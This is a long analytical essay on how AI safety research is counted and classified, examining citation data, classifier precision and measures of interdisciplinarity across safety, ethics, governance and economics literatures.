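ETO has since counted safety articles individually. It defines safety research as work on making AI systems behave as intended, with few harmful side effects, once they are in use. The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment, control and unwanted bias. It generally excludes arguments about what fairness means, most privacy research, and research on indirect effects, such as whether AI might destabilise governments. Public policy research is less likely to count, even when it discusses safety.

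This definition includes some AI ethics research and excludes the rest. A paper that measures racial bias in a credit-scoring system counts as safety research, but one that asks what a fair credit score would be does not. Similarly, ETO says that an argument that utilitarianism is the better moral theory would probably not count, but a method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would.

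To apply the definition, ETO trained a classifier on titles and abstracts. ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus reports a precision of 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles tagged as safety in the test were not about safety. Recall was 79.8%, so the classifier missed about one safety article in five. When other researchers labelled 256 of the articles a second time, their labels matched the originals for only 75%.

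The precision may be lower in practice. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, compared with about 2% of all AI articles. If the classifier wrongly tagged 1% of the other AI articles, those errors would make up about half of everything it tagged.

### Growth in research and changes in the data

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

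| Period | Safety articles | Share with an American author | Articles with an American author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 (calculated) |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 (calculated) |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 (calculated) | 21% | 11,829 |

The last column should not have fallen, because moving the period forward by a year replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Changes in the data are a more likely cause of the fall. ETO warns that some articles lack information about their authors' countries, and a larger share of such articles would make American research seem to shrink.

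Counts of disciplines are open to the same error. If a database adds a few hundred law journals, safety research may seem more interdisciplinary even if the research itself hasn't changed. Missing abstracts could also distort the counts. About half the articles in ETO's full corpus have no abstract, so the classifier can use only their titles. If law and philosophy articles lack abstracts more often than computer science articles do, the classifier will probably miss a larger share of them.

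ETO's notable clusters of AI safety research include data poisoning, explainable machine learning, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The last two are central topics in AI ethics. They appear on the list because ETO's definition of safety research includes bias, so their presence is not evidence that safety researchers have taken up ethics.

ETO does not report how widely safety research spreads across disciplines, although it has some of the data. A model compares the text of each article with Wikipedia articles about 19 disciplines and assigns the three closest matches. The labels therefore don't depend on the journal, but every article gets three disciplines, even one that is entirely about computer science. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac warns that this rule inflates the totals for academic subjects. It would also make almost any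 field look interdisciplinary. The relevance scores behind the labels would be a better basis because they could show how closely an article matches its second discipline.

### Two sets of about 30,000 articles

ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco for research on "trustworthy AI". They took keywords from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found eighteen clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched the keywords. These clusters contained 29,858 articles over five years. ETO compares this with its own figure of about 30,000 safety articles and notes that the two definitions overlap only partly.

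The totals are nearly equal by coincidence. The safety figure counts articles that the classifier tagged individually, while the trustworthy AI figure counts everything in the eighteen clusters, including articles without a keyword. Privacy is prominent in the clusters, but ETO mostly excludes it from safety. Explainability, robustness and fairness appear in both.

ETO doesn't report how many articles appear in both sets, and the number can't be calculated from the totals. If 25,000 articles were in both, they would make up 72% of the combined literature, while 5,000 would make up 9%. The same totals could therefore describe one field with two names or two fields with little overlap.

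The choice of definition can also change how separate two fields look when every citation stays the same. Take 1,000 invented citations among papers on robustness, papers that measure bias, and papers on the philosophy of fairness:

| Citations | Number |
|---|---|
| Within robustness | 350 |
| Within bias measurement | 250 |
| Within philosophy of fairness | 150 |
| Between robustness and bias measurement | 180 |
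| Between bias measurement and philosophy | 50 |
| Between robustness and philosophy | 20 |

If bias measurement counts as ethics, 200 citations (20%) cross between safety and ethics. The number falls to 70 (7%) if bias measurement counts as safety, as in ETO's definition. The broader definition of safety makes the two fields look further apart because most of the 200 citations link bias measurement to safety, and these then count as citations within safety. Claims that the fields are separate should therefore include results under at least two definitions.

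### Subject categories in Scopus

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, defined the field far more narrowly. They searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed literature, for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 608 from 1995 to June 2025. This search misses papers on robustness or alignment that use neither phrase. It also includes some off-topic papers, such as a review of battery monitoring for electric aircraft, which is among the twenty most cited.

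They report that computer science makes up 40% of the papers, engineering 14%, mathematics 12%, and arts and humanities and social sciences 7% each. These are shares of category labels, and many papers have more than one. The 608 documents have about 1,130 labels among them. Recalculating the shares gives a different picture:

| Category | Documents | Share of labels | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
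| Computer science | 455 | 40% | 75% |
| Engineering | 163 | 14% | 27% |
| Mathematics | 141 | 12% | 23% |
| Arts and humanities | 77 | 7% | 13% |
| Social sciences | 77 | 7% | 13% |
| Economics and finance | 10 | 1% | 2% |

Three quarters of the documents appeared in computer science sources. The share in humanities or social science sources is nearly twice what the published percentages suggest, though some documents may have both labels.

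A larger problem is that the categories describe the journal or conference, and each paper inherits them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the most cited papers in the set, uses social science methods to survey machine-learning researchers' opinions, but it appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* deals with the rhetoric of international competition, but it appeared in the proceedings of the AIES conference, which two computing societies publish. If Scopus classifies these sources as computer science, both papers count as computer science.

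Journal-based labels can also overstate integration. If a journal is classified under computer science, engineering and mathematics, a routine paper on image classifiers gets all three labels without combining the fields. Even if every paper were labeled correctly, the labels would show only the mix of disciplines across the collection. A set of 300 philosophy papers and 300 engineering papers is diverse, but it contains no integration if none of the papers draws on the other discipline.

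Azmi and colleagues also write that computer scientists worked with ethicists or legal scholars on less than 7% of co-authored papers, and that there is "less than 10% cross-referencing" between technical and governance research. They don't explain how they identified ethicists or counted cross-references. The cross-referencing percentage accompanies a map of keywords that appear together, which contains no citations.

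They also do not compare either figure with what chance would produce. If governance papers made up 10% of the literature, a figure just below 10% would indicate almost no separation. Neither claim is usable evidence because both lack a method and a baseline.

### How inward-looking other AI fields are

Other parts of AI research would provide a suitable baseline. In a corpus of 32,559 papers, Muntakim and colleagues found that language processing, machine learning and computer vision each cite their own community about twice as often as chance would predict. For 2022 to 2024, the ratio ranged from 1.99 to 2.26 in their graph of 138,049 real citations, and from 2.1 to 2.7 in their larger graph of 573,126 links, many of which they inferred from the papers' text.

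Papers from one community tend to have similar abstracts, which raises the inferred figures. The real citations are therefore a better baseline to compare with reference lists.

Multiplying each figure by the community's share of the corpus gives the share of citations that stay inside. The last column puts this on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (no outside citations):

| Citing papers | Share of corpus | Citations to own community, relative to chance | Share of citations that stay inside | Closure beyond chance |
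|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 41% | 1.99 | 82% | 0.70 |
| Machine learning | 29% | 2.26 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Computer vision | 30% | 2.12 | 64% | 0.48 |

Language processing has the lowest ratio of the three but is the most inward-looking. Its ratio cannot exceed 2.42 because its papers make up 41% of the corpus.

The corpus leaves out references to papers outside it, including all those in psychology, law and philosophy. A vision paper that cites ten medical studies and one other vision paper would therefore count as perfectly closed. The baseline measures only exchange among three technical communities, not their use of other disciplines.

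In *We are who we cite* (2023), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues studied influence between language processing and other academic fields. Muntakim and colleagues cite it as evidence that research communities are becoming more insular. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues report the opposite trend for AI as a whole. They analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that AI research increasingly drew on outside disciplines and depended less on its own literature.

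Both trends could be real. Vision researchers could cite more medicine while citing no more language processing, and language processing researchers could have begun citing other fields less while researchers elsewhere in AI cited them more. The choice of measure and period could also explain the difference. AI has no single level of openness to other fields with which to compare safety research.

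### Is safety research more closed?

None of these studies separates safety papers from the rest of AI and compares how the two groups cite, so the question remains open. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but did not identify where those citations came from. The average could be higher because other fields cite safety research or because safety researchers cite one another heavily.

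Existing data would allow a direct test of cross-disciplinary integration. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes safety tags that work with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research with citation links. A researcher could combine the two to count how many references in safety papers go to other safety papers, to the rest of AI and to other disciplines.

The result would be hard to compare with those for the three AI communities, because safety is so much smaller. Suppose safety makes up 2% of AI papers, and safety papers send 20% of their AI references to other safety papers. The ratio to chance would be 10, about five times the figure for vision, and safety would look extremely closed. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same data give 0.18, well below vision's 0.48, and safety would look open. Both results are largely due to size. Small specialties can easily have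 high ratios, but their authors also need the wider field's methods, so many of their references go elsewhere.

A fairer comparison would use other specialties with about as many papers, matched by year and conference, and would allow for errors in the safety tags. At ETO's reported precision and recall, a true figure of 20% would appear as about 12% if the wrongly tagged papers cited safety research only as often as chance predicts. Safety research would then look more open than it is, unless the researcher checked a sample by hand and corrected the estimate.

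## Governance and economics: what has been measured

A limited search found no study that counts citations or joint papers between technical AI safety and AI governance, law or economics. Azmi and colleagues give a figure for cross-referencing between technical and governance research but don't explain how they got it. The nearest evidence comes from maps of governance and ethics research, a study of explainable AI, and work on how economics and other disciplines cite each other.

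### Safety research counted as governance

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closest to covering technical safety and governance in one corpus. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort each paper into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, and policy and governance.

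Strauss and colleagues define AI governance research as technical and applied work on safety and reliability, so all 1,178 papers in their corpus count as governance. The corpus therefore contains plenty of technical safety research, but the study design can't show how closely that research connects with governance. The "policy and governance" category is narrower, but each paper can have only one category. If a team drafts an auditing standard and tests it on three models, the paper is classified as either testing or policy, and the data don't show that it did both.

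Strauss and colleagues also count how many citations papers receive, not who cites them, so the totals don't show whether alignment researchers cite policy papers. The finding that companies publish little on policy and governance concerns the amount of research and doesn't measure contact between fields.

Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little" joint authorship between companies and universities but give no figure. Their tables show that many co-authors work outside the eleven institutions they compare. They credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a company with two of four authors gets half a paper. On this basis, the eleven institutions account for 693 of the 1,178 safety papers. The other 41% of the authorship belongs to people at other institutions, which could include law schools and policy institutes, but the study doesn't identify them. It also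 doesn't separate departments, so an economist and a computer scientist at MIT count as the same kind of author.

In *AI safety*, an earlier bibliometric study of the safety literature, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found rapid growth since 2015 and a "severe lack" of research on concrete AI policies. This finding also concerns the amount of research, and it predates the EU's AI Act and much of today's governance research.

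### Maps of ethics and law without safety

*Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) mapped 6,084 Web of Science articles published between 2015 and 2025. The search required both "artificial intelligen*" and "ethic*" (the asterisk matches any ending), so a technical safety paper could be included only if its title, abstract or keywords mentioned both AI and ethics. The study kept only English-language records of the type "Article", which excluded most conference papers, including much of the research from FAccT, AIES and the machine-learning conferences.

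Law is a small part of this map, although two of the map's three authors are legal scholars. The journals with the most articles include six medical journals but only one that Web of Science classes as law, *Computer Law & Security Review*, with 24 articles (0.4% of the corpus).

The map shows some signs of contact with safety research. Qiu and colleagues used co-citation, which links two authors when their work appears in the same reference list. Nick Bostrom is the third most co-cited author, with a count of 245, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is fifth, with 212. If each count represents a different article, about 4% of the corpus cites Bostrom and 3.5% cites Russell.

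Even these small shares may overstate the contact between fields. Russell also co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which a medical or education researcher might cite just to define AI. Qiu and colleagues attribute all 245 of Bostrom's citations to his book *Superintelligence*, but their table counts citations by cited author, so the figure may include his other writing.

Bostrom also has the highest centrality score on the list, 0.81, which would normally mean that 81% of the shortest paths between other authors run through him. However, the software removes many links to make its maps readable. After pruning, the journal network has 277 journals and only 267 links, fewer than the 276 needed to connect them all. A network this thin rarely has more than one route between two points, so anything on that route gets a high score. If the software pruned the author network as heavily, Bostrom's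 score depends largely on which links it kept.

*Mapping Research on AI Ethics and Human Rights* (Singh, Thapliyal and colleagues, 2026) covers a more legal literature. It draws on 191 documents from a Scopus search for "AI ethics" or "ethics of artificial intelligence" and at least one term such as "human rights", "privacy law" or "AI governance". The search had no safety terms, so technical safety papers are again largely absent.

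The data also look unreliable. Singh and colleagues report 1,580 references, or about eight per document, though legal papers often cite dozens. They date their search to January 2025 but report that publications peaked in 2025. The paper's one peer reviewer approved it with reservations.

The search terms behind both maps exclude alignment papers, so neither map can show whether legal scholars and ethicists ignore safety research. To test this fairly, researchers would need to collect the two literatures separately and count the citations between them.

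### One paper standing for a discipline

The closest measurement of links between technical research and law comes from explainable AI, which ETO and others count as part of safety. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) examines citations and joint papers between the disciplines that study explainable AI. When computer scientists in this area cite law, they overwhelmingly cite one paper, "Accountable Algorithms". Their citations to philosophy are less concentrated, but a short list of papers accounts for 32% of them.

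"Accountable Algorithms" appeared in a law review, but some of its authors were computer scientists. Some citations counted as computer science drawing on law are therefore citations of work that other computer scientists helped write.

A simple total hides this concentration. One can correct for it with the effective number of cited works:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to work i. Suppose computer scientists cite law 100 times. If they cite 20 works five times each, the effective number is 20. If they cite one work 80 times and 20 others once each, it falls to 1/(0.64 + 0.002) ≈ 1.6, even though they have cited 21 works. A future count between safety and governance should report this figure alongside the total, because a field can cite one famous legal paper hundreds of times without drawing on legal research more widely.

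### Economics and computer science

Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, measured the influence of economics by how often researchers in other disciplines cite it. They found a clear rise, due largely to citations of empirical work. Computer science and operations research are exceptions, drawing mostly on economic theory. This is plausible because computer scientists who study auctions or competing software agents need game theory more than empirical estimates. Economists have also become more likely to cite other social sciences.

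These results describe whole disciplines and are very weak evidence about AI safety. If 1% of the references in ordinary AI papers went to economics, but 10% of those in safety papers did, the average for all AI papers would be only 1.18%, because safety is about 2% of AI research. Safety researchers could therefore cite economics ten times as often as other AI researchers without noticeably changing the figure for AI, let alone for computer science. Truc, Santerre and colleagues returned to the subject in *The interdisciplinarity of economics* (2023), but they too studied economics as a whole.

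Counts of citations from economics to computer science have a similar problem. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that almost 75% of papers that use AI methods cite at least one computer science paper, compared with under 30% of other papers, and that the gap appears in most or all disciplines. An economist who uses a language model to sort newspaper articles will probably cite the paper that introduced the model. That citation is counted the same way as a citation to alignment research by an economist studying the risk of losing control of AI.

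### Sixteen papers on transformative AI

Economists have begun to pay attention to the subject. In September 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held a conference at Stanford on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe its sixteen papers in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. The papers cover topics such as innovation, competition, wages, taxation and the supply of information, and only the last paper is mainly about AI safety.

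Chad Jones estimates how much society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At $10 million per life, for example, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. Jones concludes that society should probably spend more than 1% of GDP a year, and his baseline estimate is about 16%.

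An estimate like this also depends on how much risk each dollar of spending removes. An economist can assume a figure or try to derive one from evidence about which safety techniques work. Only the second approach would combine economics with technical safety research, and readers can't tell from a conference programme which one a paper uses.

The conference is also weak evidence that economists have become more interested in AI on their own, because the organisers thought economists should "radically increase" their attention to AI and asked participants to assume that transformative AI exists. Measuring integration would require checking whether the sixteen papers cite technical safety research and whether safety researchers later cite them.

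### Sorting a reference list

Checking a paper's references takes judgement. Growiec and Prettner (2026) are a good example because they are economists writing directly about misaligned AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they model several futures, from abundance to human extinction, and ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid the risk.

Their introduction and the first part of their literature review, up to the reasons why alignment is hard, cite 61 different works. Sorted by main subject, these are:

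| Subject | Works | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 30 | 49% | growth theory, automation, the effects of AI on productivity |
| AI safety and existential risk | 14 | 23% | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Turner and colleagues on why AI may seek power |
| Governance | 1 | 2% | Bengio and colleagues on managing extreme risks |
| Other | 16 | 26% | forecasts of AI progress, essays by AI company leaders |

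The 23% depends heavily on what counts as safety. Much of the work counted here is philosophy or general argument about existential risk. Including only technical analysis of how AI systems might become misaligned would leave about five works, or 8%. Moving forecasts of AI progress from "other" into safety would raise the share.

At least six of the economics works are self-citations by Growiec or Prettner, and excluding them lowers the share of economics from 49% to 44%. The share depends even more on which passage is counted. All 14 works cited in the subsection on AI as a general-purpose technology are economics, while none of the eight in the part on alignment are. The formal model later in the paper probably draws more on economics, so counting the whole reference list could lower the share of safety works.

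A reference count can miss an idea that is central to a paper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI agents can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Alignment is central to their model, and one of their five main results is that it requires continual maintenance, because it decays unless people's capacity to oversee AI grows with what the agents can do. Yet the opening pages of their introduction, which set out the argument, cite only three works, none of them about AI safety. Counting only those pages would put safety's share of references at 0%, though the literature review, which runs to about seven pages, could give a very different result.

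These two papers were chosen because they deal with AI risk, so they illustrate the method but don't represent economics or AI safety as a whole. A proper study would need a random sample of economics papers on AI, at least two people sorting the references independently, and a set of ordinary economics papers for comparison.

Reference lists may also be getting less reliable as evidence of what researchers have read. Chen (2026) had AI agents write almost all of *Hedging the Singularity*, an economics paper about investors' fear of AI. In a preface he wrote himself, he complains of poor literature reviews and lists four relevant works the agents failed to cite. One of the four, by Korinek and Suh, is among the 61 works cited in Growiec and Prettner's opening sections. If agents choose the references, a citation to a safety paper may not mean that any economist has read it.

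### A model that needs both fields

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) combines economics and machine learning more closely. Tsoy studies one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice may damage an agency's reputation. The supplier and the agencies can reduce this risk by paying for more safety training.

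Tsoy writes a firm's cost of producing one unit as

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how costly safety errors are, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β is how quickly more data reduces errors. If b = 0.4 and β = 0.5, errors add 0.04 to the cost with 100 data points and 0.02 with 400. The shape of this curve comes from machine-learning research on how errors fall as training data grow.

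He then puts the cost into a standard economic model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Safer AI models lower the firms' costs and raise their profits, but the supplier has to bargain over its fee and may not recover the full value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one also lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

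This is integration in the strict sense, because Tsoy needed both the learning curve and the market model to reach these results. The paper covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Because Tsoy is the only author, it adds no links to a co-authorship network, but a citation count would include his references to both machine learning and economics. He writes that economic incentives have received less attention than technical methods, but he doesn't measure the difference.

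### What citation databases leave out

Much research on AI governance, economics and safety first appears as working papers, think-tank reports or forum posts. If a database doesn't include a report, it also omits the report's references. If an indexed paper cites that report, the database may store the reference as text without recording the report's discipline.

Gaps in publication and citation data can be large even for famous research. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected them from the company's website. They also noted that their data lacked the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including these would raise the total they recorded for OpenAI's generative AI research, 17,709 citations, by about 73%.

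The omissions affect some disciplines more than others. Of the 14 works on safety and existential risk cited in Growiec and Prettner's opening sections, at least eleven are books, preprints, reports or forum posts. More than half of the 30 economics works appeared in journals or edited volumes. In a database limited to journals, edited volumes and conference papers, safety works would therefore make up roughly one in seven of the two groups combined, down from about a third.

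An invented example shows when such gaps distort a measure of separation. Suppose a database contains half of all safety works and 30% of governance works, and records a citation only if it contains both the citing and the cited work:

| Citations | True number | Share recorded | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to safety | 600 | 25% | 150 |
| Governance to governance | 300 | 9% | 27 |
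| Safety to governance | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Governance to safety | 60 | 15% | 9 |

The share of citations that cross between the fields falls from 10% in the true numbers to 7.8% in the recorded ones. The odds ratio, which is the product of the two within-field counts divided by the product of the two crossing counts, is 75 in both.

But the odds ratio is reliable only if the database's gaps are random within each field. A policy institute's report on model evaluations is more likely than a law journal article to cite technical safety research, and less likely to be in the database. If the database therefore records only three of the nine citations from governance to safety, the odds ratio rises to 225, and the fields look three times as separate as they are.

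A researcher could avoid part of this problem by taking references from the full texts instead of a database. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety corpus would be a good place to start, since it covers both technical and policy work and nearly all its full texts are available. Splitting the corpus into technical and governance papers and matching their references would give a first estimate of how often each group cites the other.

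## What citations to other disciplines are used for

To find out how safety and governance papers use each other, someone has to read the sentences around each citation. Even a complete count of the citations between them would not show this.

Sudharsan and colleagues examined citations in research that combines language processing with social science. They found 2,031 such papers from 2014 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology and extracted 50,050 in-text references. They counted a reference as interdisciplinary if it cited work outside computer science and linguistics, and 41% of the references did. Papers on subjects such as political opinion or mental health almost have to draw on other disciplines, so this share is probably higher than in most technical research.

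### Seven purposes

Five readers, three of them authors of the study, labelled 998 references from 248 papers by purpose. The table covers the 950 references on which at least two readers agreed.

| Purpose | How the authors use the cited work | Outside the discipline | Within the discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related work | mention it as relevant or as an example | 163 (39%) | 202 (38%) |
| Substantiation | support a claim with it | 98 (24%) | 86 (16%) |
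| Use | apply its method or tool almost unchanged | 54 (13%) | 115 (21%) |
| Analysis | compare it with their own work or criticise it | 31 (8%) | 77 (14%) |
| Definition | take the meaning of a term from it | 23 (6%) | 14 (3%) |
| Basis | build on its method or idea | 18 (4%) | 26 (5%) |
| Substantiation and basis | support a claim with it, then build on that claim | 26 (6%) | 17 (3%) |

Two or three people read each reference, along with the surrounding paragraph and the paper's abstract. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.596, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any two readers agreed about 70% of the time, compared with about 24% expected by chance. Readers often disagreed about whether a paper used a reference only to support a claim or also built on it, which is the distinction that matters most for integration.

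The codebook gives an example of a passing citation from a paper that measures economic policy uncertainty by counting keywords in the news. It suggests that future work could draw on research on lexicon induction, the automatic construction of word lists, and cites four papers without describing what any of them found. The study would be the same without these citations. The four papers are about language processing, but authors often cite work from other disciplines in the same way.

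An integrative citation appears in a paper on whether systems that detect depression from tweets work equally well for different demographic groups. Programs that analyse text often discard very common words, known as stop words, which usually include pronouns. The authors cite a finding that people with depression use pronouns differently, and so they take pronouns off the stop list. Without that finding, the program would have analysed different data. Sudharsan and colleagues describe this step in their codebook as removing pronouns, but taking words off a stop list keeps them in the data.

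Overall, authors tend to take claims and definitions from other disciplines and methods from their own. Substantiation and definition make up 29% of references to other disciplines and 19% of references within the authors' own, while use and analysis make up 21% and 36%. There is no sign that authors build on outside work less often. They build on the cited work in 11% of references to other disciplines and 8% of references within their own, a difference small enough to be chance. The sample was balanced across the sections of papers, so these percentages don't describe the literature as a whole.

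### How rare deep engagement is

A paper may cite the same work several times for different purposes. Sudharsan and colleagues therefore also wanted one score for how deeply a paper engages with each work it cites. Two researchers rated 100 pairs of a paper and a cited work from 1 to 5. Their agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.84. Sudharsan and colleagues then fitted a model to predict the ratings:

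$$\ln\frac{P(Y>j)}{P(Y\le j)} = \sum_x \beta_x \ln(1+n_x) - \theta_j$$

Y is the rating and j is a level from 1 to 4. $n_x$ is the number of times the paper cites the work for purpose x or in section x, $\beta_x$ is the weight of that purpose or section, and $\theta_j$ is the threshold for exceeding level j. The logarithm makes the first mention count for more than the tenth. A "basis" citation was one of the strongest signs of deep engagement and so, less obviously, was a mention in the appendix.

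The model put 64% of 34,956 pairs at level 1, 27% at level 2 and 7% at level 3. Only 814 pairs (2.3%) reached level 4 or 5, an average of about 0.4 per paper. The median paper had no citation at either level.

The 2.3% figure is uncertain because it depends on two automatic steps. First, a language model labelled the purposes, and it was least accurate on the deepest ones. On the test set, it gave the two "basis" labels to about 26 references, compared with 18 in the human labels, and was right for 8 of the 26. The rating model then chose the exact level 56% of the time. If it wrongly raised 1% of the shallower pairs to level 4 or 5, those errors would make up about 42% of the 814 pairs at those levels.

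A paper with forty references can build on only a few of them, so the low figure is not necessarily a criticism of the field. A better comparison is between outside work and work within the discipline. Average engagement was deeper within the discipline in every year except 2014. This seems to conflict with the hand labels, in which authors built on outside work about as often as on work within the discipline. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because authors usually mention a tool or dataset in several sections and each mention raises its score, while a theory that shaped the research question may appear only once.

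The score can also miss borrowing. *Personality Matters*, a 2025 paper on which language models people prefer to work with, takes its classification of personalities from cognitive science but has no citation at level 4 or 5. Sudharsan and colleagues explain that the paper includes little discussion of why this classification suits its analysis. Yet its method uses a concept from another discipline, which would count as integration under the National Academies' definition. The score therefore partly measures how thoroughly authors discuss and justify what they borrow.

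Sudharsan and colleagues leave tests in other fields to later work, so these percentages can't be applied to AI safety. The labels would suit AI safety papers well, though. In the earlier example of two papers on training from human ratings, the passing mention of a philosopher would probably be labeled "related work" and the borrowed voting rule "use".

### A few famous works

Computer scientists who study explainable AI, as noted earlier, concentrate their citations to law on one paper and many of those to philosophy on a short list. The lists in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, which end in December 2022 and are now history, allow a comparison with other disciplines:

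| Discipline cited | Share going to the most cited work | Share going to the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.4% | 80% |
| Philosophy | 6.4% | 32% |
| Psychology | 1.0% | 7% |
| Computer science | 1.4% | 7% |

The figures for law come from very few citations. The percentages in the law list all fit a total of 54, or possibly 108, which would give the top paper, "Accountable Algorithms", 24 or 48 citations. The effective number of cited works is about 5 for law and between 48 and 78 for philosophy. Computer scientists therefore cited a broader range of philosophy than the 32% suggests.

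The discipline labels are also imprecise. Three of the ten philosophy works have "causality" or "cause and effect" in their titles, and two of these, *Causality* and *Causality: Models, Reasoning and Inference*, look like separate records of one book by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist. These three works account for 12 of the 32 percentage points. The psychology list includes a machine learning paper on attribution methods for deep neural networks.

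Citations may be concentrated on a few works for two different reasons. The works may form a shared canon that people in the field have read and use as common ground. Researchers who borrow a theory of explanation will cite the works that set it out, just as economists who use game theory cite the same few founders. Alternatively, the citations may be ritual, with authors copying a reference from earlier papers because readers and reviewers expect to see it.

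"Contrastive Explanation", the most cited philosophy work, can be cited with or without influencing the research. It is about the idea that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Suppose one team cites it in the introduction and then builds a program that ranks the inputs behind a loan decision. The ranking doesn't explain why the bank made that decision instead of another, so the citation has no effect on the program. Another team cites it and builds a program that tells applicants why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, then tests whether they find this more useful. Both citations count equally in the total, even though only the second team used the idea.

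Several checks would help to distinguish a canon from a ritual:

- Where authors cite the work. A canon should appear in methods and discussions as well as introductions.
- What they say about it. People who have read a book mention different parts of it, while copied citations tend to repeat the same sentence, or even the same error in the title or year.
- Whether they also cite its critics. Someone who knows the debate about a theory will probably know the main objections.
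- Whether specialists cite it too. If philosophers of explanation rarely cite a work that computer scientists treat as the standard source, computer scientists may be copying from one another.

The philosophy works most cited by philosophers who study explainable AI differ markedly from those most cited by computer scientists. This suggests that the two disciplines don't share a canon. It doesn't prove that computer scientists cite philosophy only as a formality, because they may need different parts of it from those that interest philosophers.

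### Measures that disagree

Citation purposes are expensive to label, so most researchers use indicators that they can calculate from reference lists. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, tested whether these indicators agree. They applied 23 of them, including eight versions of Rao–Stirling diversity, to articles published in 2010 in 224 subject categories of the Web of Science database. If all the indicators captured interdisciplinarity, they should rank the categories in a similar order. The table shows how far apart the ranks were for five categories, with 1 as the most interdisciplinary:

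| Subject category | Highest rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoscience and nanotechnology | 3 | 209 |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 3 | 217 |
| Information and library science | 3 | 185 |
| Law | 4 | 213 |
| Mathematics | 42 | 224 |

Some disagreement between the indicators is reasonable because they measure different things. For example, betweenness centrality measures a category's position among other categories, while diversity measures how varied its references are. *Betweenness and diversity in journal citation networks as measures of interdisciplinarity* concludes that betweenness reflects the presence of many disciplines more than their integration.

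Disagreement between versions of the same indicator is harder to justify. Two versions of Rao–Stirling diversity that differ only in how they measure the distance between disciplines had a correlation of just 0.18. One version treats two disciplines as close if they cite the same disciplines, and the other if they cite each other.

This choice would matter a great deal for safety and ethics. Suppose each field makes 100 citations: 40 to itself, 2 to the other field and 58 to machine learning. Machine learning papers cite each field 10 times. The two citation profiles are similar, with a cosine of

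$$\frac{40\cdot2 + 2\cdot40 + 58\cdot58}{40^2+2^2+58^2} = 0.71$$

so the distance is 0.29. The other version divides the 4 citations between the fields by 152, the number of citations that each field makes and receives. The result is 0.03, which gives a distance of 0.97. A paper that takes half its references from safety and half from ethics would then score 0.15 under one version and 0.49 under the other. An analyst could make the same paper look ordinary or highly interdisciplinary without changing a single citation.

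A field's diversity rank can also depend on whether its papers are measured individually or together. Mathematics ranked 221st when Wang and Schneider averaged the diversity of individual papers but 79th when they pooled all the references in the category. They say the reason is unclear, but one possibility is that each mathematics paper draws on a narrow area that differs from paper to paper. The two sets of ranks had a correlation of 0.91 across all categories, so a high overall correlation does not guarantee agreement about any one field.

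A high score can be unremarkable. In one version of Rao–Stirling diversity, nearly every category scored between 0.9 and 1. Wang and Schneider recommend that people stop using the current measures in policy studies because "they have no warrant". That conclusion is strong for a test that had no independent standard of interdisciplinarity. When measures disagree about a category, some must be wrong, but the test can't show which. The disagreement does justify asking anyone who reports such a score to repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices.

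### Authors, references and experts

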